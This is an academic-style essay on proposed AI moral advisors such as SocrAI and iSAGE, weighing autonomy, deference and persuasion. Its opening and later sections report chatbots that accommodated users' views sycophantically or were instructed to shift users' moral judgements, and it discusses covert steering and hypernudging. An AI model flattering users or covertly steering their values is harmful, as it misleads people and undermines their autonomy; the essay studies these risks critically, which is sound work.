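This is weaker evidence against deference than it looks, because the chatbot gave people little to defer to. It affirmed what the participant was doing in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisors. When the researchers asked the same model directly how to divide the money, it gave all £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. When it named a sum in conversation, it suggested £36.70 on average, almost the same as the human advisors. Maier and colleagues conclude that it had accommodated its users' views.

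The experiment therefore supports Lara's complaint about unquestioned values more than his worry about deference. A chatbot that adjusts its advice to what people already want is unlikely to tell a utilitarian to give away half his income. Participants also rated advisors who agreed with them as less manipulative, so users may not see such agreement as a fault. Developers could presumably train an advisor to disagree more, but it might then be less popular.

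### Advice that a racist can ignore

Lara fears that users will accept moral AI's advice too easily, but Klincewicz thinks the people who most need to change will ignore it. He imagines John, a white American who grew up among racists and sees a police officer verbally abusing a Chinese person. John does not report it. Klincewicz then supposes that John has moral AI, which points out that the victim is Chinese. John takes this as a reason to say nothing. Even if he has given fairness and benevolence full weight and the system advises him to report the officer, he won't, because he does not think these values apply fully to Chinese people. If the system responded by changing his weights, he would protest that he cares a great deal about fairness.

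The example shows a gap in Savulescu and Maslen's list of values. A weight records how much fairness matters to John but not whom he thinks he must treat fairly. Giubilini and Savulescu's filters might not help either, since John is not asking for advice on killing or stealing.

Klincewicz would instead build a machine that tells John he ought to report the officer and supports this with arguments from Kant, utilitarianism or Rawls. John might then see that his racism conflicts with moral theories he can't easily dismiss. Or he might trust the machine more than his prejudices, because people often trust automated systems more than they should. Klincewicz finds this second possibility "particularly promising".

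Lara could welcome the first possibility, since John would be responding to reasons he can examine. The second is that John defers to the machine. Klincewicz says his machine would respect autonomy because it persuades and does not coerce, and he distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation that uses reasons to obstruct someone's thinking. But if John reports the officer because he overestimates the machine, its arguments have had little influence on his decision, though someone who cares mainly about the victim might reasonably not mind.

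### Filters and persuasion

Lara and Deckers say that the values in these advisors are the user's own. This is not quite true of the artificial moral advisor, because experts would set basic moral filters for every version. Lara and Deckers mention constraints, but they give the example of constraints from Catholic experts, and so confuse the filters with a version that a user is free to choose.

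The filters are a fairly small imposition because they limit what the advisor recommends, not what the user does, and Giubilini and Savulescu want users to know about these limits. Their hope that the advisor might one day become a "persuader" is more troubling. A persuader would engage with people's existing morality and psychology to help them move towards more objective moral codes. It would try to change users' principles as well as tell them what those principles imply. That need not violate autonomy if it gives people good reasons and leaves them to judge. But users would have to be able to tell when it was trying to change their principles, and recent experiments suggest that they might not be able to.

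Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, built one chatbot that reasoned from moral rules and another that reasoned from overall welfare. In their first study, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone, discussed them with one of the chatbots a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that. People moved towards their chatbot's principles. Right after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in how strongly they favoured rules and by 0.98 in how strongly they favoured welfare. Two weeks later, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73.

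A second study, of 274 Americans, included a group who used no chatbot. The rule-based chatbot again strengthened people's leaning towards rules. The researchers' statistical analysis linked this shift to lower support for new policies that the chatbots had not discussed, on matters as different as abortion and compulsory military service. The welfare-based chatbot had no comparable effect on people's views of these policies.

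Nobody in these studies chose a chatbot for its principles, as a user of the artificial moral advisor would. Still, the results suggest that someone who mildly favours utilitarianism and picks the utilitarian version might become much more utilitarian by using it. Lara does not raise this problem, and he expects users' values to stay the same.

The 53 young adults in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* rated the persuasive chatbot as no more or less convincing than a neutral one. But when it pushed for stricter judgements, their average rating of how immoral the events were rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a nine-point scale, and was 4.7 two weeks later. When it pushed for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later. The chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale. Extreme ratings tend to drift there anyway, but the researchers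 say further analyses rule this out as the explanation.

### An advisor that learns who you are

Savulescu and Giubilini have since criticised their own earlier proposals. In *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues 2024), written with three co-authors, they adopt Lara and Deckers's classification and put both older advisors in the auxiliary category. They say that these advisors treat a person's values as static. People often don't know what they value until they have made a choice, and their choices can change their values. A user could update the settings, but the advisor would not notice by itself that her values had changed. This objection overlaps with Lara's, but he worries that users won't question their values, while Giubilini and colleagues worry that the advisor won't keep up with them.

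Giubilini and colleagues propose iSAGE, a language model fitted to one person's record. The user would choose the material, which could include reflections on ethical topics, social media posts, questionnaire answers, conversations about moral dilemmas and data on behaviour. iSAGE would infer from this what she values and how her values have changed. Asked for advice, it might answer that someone who has made her choices tends to put certain values above others, and would therefore probably choose one option over another. It would also report the factors behind its answer, the weight given to each and its level of confidence. They present this as a theoretical proposal, and nobody has yet tested such a system as a moral guide.

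Their main example is Alex, who cares deeply about family and loyalty. She calls her parents every week and visits them every holiday until she takes a job with long hours and frequent travel. With access to her calendar and email, iSAGE detects that the gaps between visits are growing and suggests video calls before her next trips. It also tells her that over the past year family and loyalty have become less important to her than career and success. Alex can then ask herself whether she wants to become this kind of person. iSAGE could also show her how her character might change in future.

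Giubilini and colleagues describe Alex in two ways that are hard to combine. If she still values her family as much as ever, she is failing to live up to her values and the video calls would help. If she now cares more about her career, she is acting on her values and there is nothing to correct. Her calendar looks the same in both cases, so Alex has to decide which description is true, or which she wants to be true. This answers Lara's charge of passivity better than anything in the older proposals, because Alex is thinking about what she values and iSAGE has shown her something she might have missed.

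iSAGE's advice is less convincing than its observations. Suppose Alex must choose between a business trip and her father's birthday. A system that reasons from her recent choices might tell her that someone like her would take the trip. That may be an accurate prediction, but the fact that she has been neglecting her father is not a reason to do it again. For Lara, autonomy depends on whether Alex endorses her preferences on reflection. A record of them can help her ask that question, but it can't answer it for her.

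Leuenberger (2025), in *Against Personalized AI Moral Advisors*, draws on earlier work by the philosopher Matthieu Queloz to argue that the personal nature of practical deliberation counts against personalised advisors and in favour of general ones. Queloz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors*, develops the argument and concludes that both kinds have fundamental limits, because truths about values are "asystematic", meaning roughly that they need not fit together into a single coherent system. If he is right, even a complete record of how Alex has balanced work and family might not settle what she should do about the birthday. According to *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, a reply to another of his commentaries, Queloz also thinks that personalising an advisor and having it reason with the user are not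 enough to prevent manipulation by bad actors.

iSAGE's explanations partly answer the passivity objection, because Alex could see how its advice follows from the values it attributes to her. But she would not have to read them, and the people in the trolley experiment followed advice just as readily when it came without an argument. Giubilini and colleagues reply that even a user who rejects iSAGE's account of her has to think about whether it fits, and so may learn something about herself.

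If iSAGE stopped working, Alex would keep what she had learned about her priorities, so she might do better on Lara and Deckers's test than someone whose advisor had only chosen eggs for her. But she might be no better at noticing later changes in herself, since iSAGE had been detecting them for her. Giubilini and colleagues admit that she could even get worse at it, because users might lose confidence in their ability to describe themselves correctly. Giubilini and colleagues call this "a sort of moral deskilling". An environmentalist who learned how far she had fallen short might also give up on the cause.

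## Whether the Socratic assistant escapes the same objections

Lara's alternative, SocrAI, is a conversational program that questions users' answers to moral problems to find weaknesses in their reasoning, then leaves the decision to them. Lara and Deckers model it on Socrates, whom Plato compared to a midwife because he only helped other people give birth to their own knowledge. Lara says that SocrAI differs from its rivals because it trains users to decide alone, makes them participate fully, and stays neutral on substantive values (claims about what is right or good). It holds users only to procedural values (standards for how to reason).

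SocrAI checks whether the user's factual claims are true, his concepts are clear and his arguments are valid, and whether his conclusion is plausible given ethical theory, common sense and the law. It also warns him when he is in no state to think well, and advises him on how to carry out his decision. Some older teaching programs worked similarly. One was about Dax Cowart, a real patient with severe burns who wanted his doctors to stop treating him. Students watched interviews with Cowart, his mother, his doctor and his lawyer. The program periodically asked them whether the doctors should let him die, then showed them material that might change their minds.

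### One dilemma, three machines

Suppose Ana looks after her father, who has dementia. Every evening he asks when his wife will be home. She died two years ago, and Ana wonders whether to tell him.

A machine that makes moral decisions would settle the question for Ana. It might order her to lie if a utilitarian had built it, because the truth upsets him, but it would order her to tell the truth if its designer thought lying was always wrong. She would obey without needing to know why.

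An advisor like moral AI would start from weights Ana had chosen, say 1 for benevolence and 0.6 for honesty. If lying fully upholds benevolence and fully compromises honesty, it scores 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Telling the truth scores −0.4, so the advisor recommends the lie. Ana can refuse the recommendation, but she has taken no part in the weighing.

SocrAI would first ask Ana for her own answer. Suppose she plans to tell her father that her mother is at the shops, because the truth would only hurt him. SocrAI could then use questions from Lara and Deckers's list. If it asked "What makes you think that?", she might remember that he wept when she last told him, but calmed down once they talked about her mother. If she says this isn't really lying, SocrAI could ask what she means by the word. It could also remind her that she once said doctors should never deceive patients for their own good, and ask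 whether she is aware that the two views conflict. It could point out, too, that she has hardly slept. Ana might still decide to lie, or she might ask her father what he misses about his wife, and SocrAI could suggest how to begin that conversation.

Ana does much more of the thinking with SocrAI than with the other machines, but its choice of questions still influences her. A question about how much her father wept makes the lie look kinder, while one about doctors makes it look worse. Both questions are fair, and the rules of good reasoning don't determine which to ask first.

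A badly designed SocrAI could steer people while appearing only to ask questions. The chatbot in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* did something like this because researchers instructed it to. SocrAI's designers would instruct it not to steer users, but users might not notice if it did so anyway.

### Whether SocrAI is neutral

Lara and Deckers say SocrAI would not commit users to any "pre-designed ethical perspectives". But they also want it to tell users that their judgements must be coherent in light of an "ultimate value criterion" that gives meaning to them all. In their example, someone defends one action because it serves everyone's happiness and another because it respects a person, whatever the effect on happiness. SocrAI should ask this person for a further criterion that reconciles the two reasons.

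Logic doesn't require such a criterion, since a person can consistently think that happiness and respect both matter and that neither always outweighs the other. The philosopher W. D. Ross held a similar view. He thought we have several basic duties and must judge in each case which is weightiest. Lara and Deckers mention a program based partly on Ross's theory as an example of the bias they want to avoid. Yet SocrAI would keep asking Ross's followers for a master principle that they think does not exist, while a utilitarian could supply one at once. If Queloz is right that values need not form a single system, it is also a mistake to demand such a principle.

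Lara later grants that several irreconcilable moral positions can be acceptable, and wants SocrAI to present as many of them as possible. This allows for disagreement between people but leaves open whether one person may hold several basic values without ranking them.

He also says that moral values must be justifiable from an impersonal standpoint that gives equal consideration to everyone's beliefs and interests. He treats this as a formal requirement of morality. Ana could favour her father and still meet it by arguing that everyone should look after their own parents. But people who think loyalty to family or nation needs no impersonal justification would disagree with Lara about morality, even if their logic were faultless.

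Lara's plan to use virtual reality raises a similar problem. It would let users experience a situation as someone else does, to give them "cognitive" empathy, an understanding of what others think and feel that does not include a wish to help them. Lara thinks this keeps SocrAI neutral, but a designer must still choose whose experience to simulate. If a user is deciding whether to eat meat, putting her in the place of a pig suggests that the pig's experience matters, which may be what she is unsure about.

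Lara considers the objection that a neutral SocrAI could not tell moral progress from greater skill in arguing, and might turn its users into sophists. He replies that consistency, clear concepts and factual accuracy are enough to rule out many widely accepted moral positions. This is plausible, since a lot of racism, for example, rests on false beliefs. But suppose that John, the racist in Klincewicz's example, says openly that he cares only about white people and applies this consistently. His factual beliefs may be true and his logic sound. Only the requirement of equal consideration then counts against him, and that looks like a substantive moral claim.

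SocrAI can therefore stay neutral and leave John's view unchallenged, or challenge it and give up some neutrality. Challenging him seems better, but it would mean that SocrAI has a moral filter, as the artificial moral advisor does. Giubilini and Savulescu are more open about their advisor's filter. A challenge is still a much smaller imposition than an order, because John can hear it and keep his view.

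The plausibility test could also slow moral change. Lara and Deckers would have SocrAI ask, "Do you know that this is not a common value?" In a slave-owning society, SocrAI would have asked abolitionists this question, but not slave owners. Lara and Deckers intend the question only to make people think more carefully, but it would require more of this thinking from dissenters than from anyone else.

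### Emotion and self-knowledge

Giubilini and colleagues, who proposed iSAGE, doubt that SocrAI's standards of rigour are neutral. They say its emphasis on logical argument may favour cognitivism, the view that moral judgements express beliefs that can be true or false, and so limit the role of emotions. The charge about cognitivism is fairly weak, because someone who thinks moral judgements express attitudes can still want those attitudes to be consistent.

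The objection about emotions is more serious, because Lara and Deckers themselves say that moral judgement requires emotional sensitivity. Lara also writes that autonomous moral decisions always involve feeling and motivation as well as thought. Yet he wants SocrAI to train strictly intellectual capacities, which leaves out part of what he thinks good judgement needs.

Giubilini and colleagues also object that assistants like SocrAI rely on introspection. SocrAI asks Ana for her reasons, but she may not know them. She might say she lies out of kindness when her main motive is to avoid a painful evening. SocrAI can still help her see whether kindness is a good reason to lie, since that doesn't depend on her motive. But Lara's idea of autonomy requires people to act on values they identify with, and questions about Ana's stated reasons may never uncover her actual motives.

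### Trust in the questioner

Lara and Deckers worry about people's trust in advisors, but they also want people to trust SocrAI for its reliability. They expect it to persuade users more than a human partner could, because people believe that machines lack certain human failings. They suggest that "up-to-date statistics" on a system's past success could increase this trust, though it is unclear what would count as success for a system that gives no moral verdicts. They conclude that if people reason with a machine more reliable than themselves, "resisting the force of reason will be much more difficult".

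Relying on an assistant's questions is safer than relying on its verdicts, because the user still has to find an answer. But some of SocrAI's questions contain verdicts. When it asks Ana, "Are you aware that your assertion has no scientific basis?", it is telling her that the assertion has none, and if she trusts SocrAI she may drop it without checking. The trolley experiment by Krügel and colleagues makes this a reasonable worry, although its participants didn't have to answer questions from an AI.

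Lara later proposed letting users pause the conversation to ask where SocrAI's data came from and what authority the source had, a safeguard he preferred to publishing a success rate. This would help Ana check a claim about dementia, but it would help her less if SocrAI told her that her analogy with doctors was invalid and she couldn't follow why.

Lara also changed his position on whether an assistant should adapt its speech to the user's personality and emotional state. In 2020 he and Deckers welcomed this because it would increase trust. In 2021 Lara ruled such techniques out because they could make users too dependent or help a malicious designer manipulate them. He also wanted SocrAI to have no recognisably human or animal form. He admits that users may find such a cold assistant off-putting, but expects them to get used to it, as they did to online shopping, and thinks shy or irritable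 people might even prefer it.

The later position fits Lara's view of autonomy better, but it makes SocrAI, whose questions are already demanding, less attractive. Lara concedes that only people who share Socrates' belief in the examined life to some extent will be willing to use it, and John probably doesn't share it. Klincewicz's complaint that the people who most need moral advice will ignore it therefore applies to SocrAI as well. Children may be willing to use it but are more vulnerable. The interviewee in Nautilus' *Can AI Help Us Be Better People?* was asked whether children should grow up with a Socratic assistant, and favoured being more protective of them because they are still developing.

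SocrAI also has to pass the test that Lara and Deckers set for advisors, which is whether people decide better after they stop using the machine. Lara thinks it foreseeable that practice in dialogue will teach users to decide critically by themselves. It may, but a user could also come to rely on SocrAI to find his contradictions, just as Alex might rely on iSAGE to notice changes in her priorities.

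One of SocrAI's functions is also very close to advising. After the user has made a moral decision, Lara and Deckers want SocrAI to work out what behaviour would best fit it. They model this function on software that suggests diagnoses and treatments to doctors. If Ana decides in general to be kind to her father, and SocrAI then tells her which words would be kindest, it has done some of the moral thinking for her.

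### Inspiration and authority

In *Rage against the authority machines*, Ethan Landes, Cristina Voinea and Radu Uszkai defend Socratic assistants by distinguishing deference from inspiration. If a friend tells you it is raining and you believe him, you defer to him, but if he points at the window, you see for yourself. An authority machine gives advice that people are meant to follow to the letter, while an inspiration machine helps them make up their own minds.

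Besides the need to practise moral skills, Landes and his co-authors give two reasons for preferring inspiration in moral matters. Someone who merely knows that stealing from a friend is wrong may not know what to do in a new case, but someone who understands why it is wrong can work it out. People who defer also leave moral thinking to others, so their community may follow a mistaken priest or philosopher for longer.

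Landes and his co-authors call exhaustive systems the purest authority machines. They also put moral AI and the artificial moral advisor in this category, and say these work only for people who already have the right values. They class SocrAI and iSAGE as inspiration machines. That label seems generous for iSAGE, which would tell Alex what someone like her would probably choose. Voinea, one of Landes's co-authors, also co-wrote the iSAGE proposal.

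Lara and Deckers's own account shows that asking questions is not enough. They point out that a machine can instruct a diner by asking her whether she is sure she wants the steak, and that a plain assertion can inspire her if she treats it as something to think about. Much depends on the user's attitude, because people must take SocrAI seriously enough to consider its questions, but not so seriously that they defer to it. Advertising its reliability, as Lara and Deckers suggest, would make people more likely to consider its questions but would also make deference harder to avoid.

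Another problem is that, by Landes and his co-authors' definition, moral enhancement has to improve people's motivation to act morally, while SocrAI is meant to improve their reasoning. Lara hopes that better reasoning will motivate people indirectly, because they are more likely to act on conclusions they have worked out for themselves. That is possible, but Ana could still snap at her father when she is tired, even after reasoning her way to a kinder answer.

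### What SocrAI may do by nudging

Lara and Rodríguez-López (2024) propose adding nudges to SocrAI, which Landes and his co-authors welcome. Lara and Rodríguez-López accept nudges that give information or prompt reflection, provided that users can easily recognise and resist them. SocrAI could stress that a source is credible, remind a user that he said the opposite last week, or show a coloured light when he is too tired to decide well. They reject wording that secretly pushes users towards doubt, even though SocrAI is supposed to encourage doubt, because a user who notices the trick afterwards has lost the chance to object. They are stricter than Lara was in 2021, and now say that even Klincewicz's Stoic nudges are not neutral.

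Lara and Rodríguez-López are more permissive about motivation. SocrAI could remind users of commitments they have made. This would partly answer the complaint about introspection, because it would compare what users say with what they do. SocrAI could also praise their progress or tell them when they are doing better than other people. Lara and Rodríguez-López admit that some users would find such nudges hard to resist, and that designers would have to study the user's psychology first. Nudging users in this way would be close to the hypernudging that Lara had warned against.

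### How SocrAI could assess moral reasoning

Lara and Deckers deny that computers can make moral judgements, yet Lara writes that SocrAI would "itself make ethical judgements about the user's answers". He means judgements about whether the answers meet its standards of rigour. He says that SocrAI needs no consciousness or free will to apply these standards because they are purely formal. He also expects the standards to conflict less often than the moral principles that designers give to machines meant to do the right thing.

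This is a good reply for contradictions and factual errors. A computer doesn't need to care about Ana's father to find that two of her statements conflict. But some of SocrAI's other tasks are less formal. Lara and Deckers say that concepts such as death, guilt and person have strong normative elements, so they want ethics experts to help configure the software. SocrAI also has to select which reasons are worth raising when it asks, "What about this other reason?"

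In Geoff's second case, the animals speak, and a useful Socratic assistant would ask him whether that changes anything. Lara and Deckers expect a computer to miss the importance of such a fact. If they are right, SocrAI would fail Geoff when he most needed it. If SocrAI can recognise the fact's importance, a deciding machine could too, and Lara and Deckers lose one of their main arguments against deciding machines. They could reply that failing to ask a question does less harm than giving a wrong order, because Geoff can still hear the animals and think for himself. That is a good reason to leave the decision with Geoff, but it doesn't depend on any limit on what machines can judge.

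### Tests of language models as moral assistants

In 2021 Lara thought a human teacher was still much more agile in conversation than a machine. Language models have since removed most of that disadvantage, and researchers have begun to test how well these models can assist moral reasoning.

Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, agree with Lara and Deckers that an assistant should reason with its user, but criticize them for not specifying what patterns of reasoning it should follow. They propose that the assistant first work out what an abstract value requires in a particular situation, then check whether an action meets that requirement. In one of their cases, a terminally ill patient wants a doctor's help to die. The assistant reasons that the value of sanctity requires the doctor to uphold the sanctity of life, and that helping the patient die would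 violate that requirement.

Galatolo and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o models to generate dilemmas and arguments, and human judges rated the arguments. They then tested 18 open models, leaving out reasoning models. Each model rated existing arguments and wrote new ones. A classifier trained on the human ratings scored the new arguments. The table shows the highest accuracy any model reached on each task.

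| Step | Rating existing arguments | Writing new arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Working out what a value requires | 42% | 80% |
| Checking an action against the requirement | 71% | 98% |

The 42% is lower partly because that task had five possible ratings, while the others had two outcomes. The marks for new arguments are approximate because the classifier was right only 75% of the time when tested. The best model had a combined score of 62 and the worst had 25. Current models are much stronger than these, so the scores are weak evidence of what SocrAI could do now.

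Models did worse at working out what a value requires than at applying the result, which suggests that the less formal part of SocrAI's job is also the harder part. Models that wrote good arguments were usually better at rating arguments too, but there were exceptions. SocrAI would mostly assess other people's arguments, so how well a model writes its own is an unreliable guide to how well it would do this.

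The framework also departs from Lara's idea of neutrality. Galatolo and colleagues want "relevant moral authorities" to provide the assistant's values, because an assistant that used only the user's principles might become an echo chamber. They also cite earlier findings that most language models aligned with predominantly Western moral principles. Anyone who built SocrAI from such a model would have to correct for this before calling the assistant neutral.

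*Staying with the Uncertainty* (2026) is closer to a test of Socratic conversation. One language model played a user with an ethical dilemma, and another played an advisor. Three of the advisor's strategies were meant to help the user stay with the uncertainty, by offering more perspectives, leaving tensions unresolved or reflecting on the reasoning process. The researchers compared these with an ordinary advisor, a persuasive one and a sycophantic one. The simulated user answered questionnaires before and after each conversation. All six strategies produced distinguishable conversations. The uncertainty strategies differed in the quality of engagement they sustained, not in how much they changed the simulated user's position.

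The result fits Lara's view that a conversation can be worthwhile even if the user's opinion stays the same. But the users were all simulated, and they were imperfect substitutes for people. No single model was best at simulating them, and the way the researchers described a character affected how realistically its opinion changed. Simulated users also have no moral skills that a conversation could improve or weaken.

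SocrAI is meant to improve people's reasoning, but the chatbot experiments with human participants measured changes in opinion. To test Lara's main claim, researchers would have to give some people an assistant that questions them and others one that gives advice, take both away after a few months, and compare how well the two groups reason about new problems.
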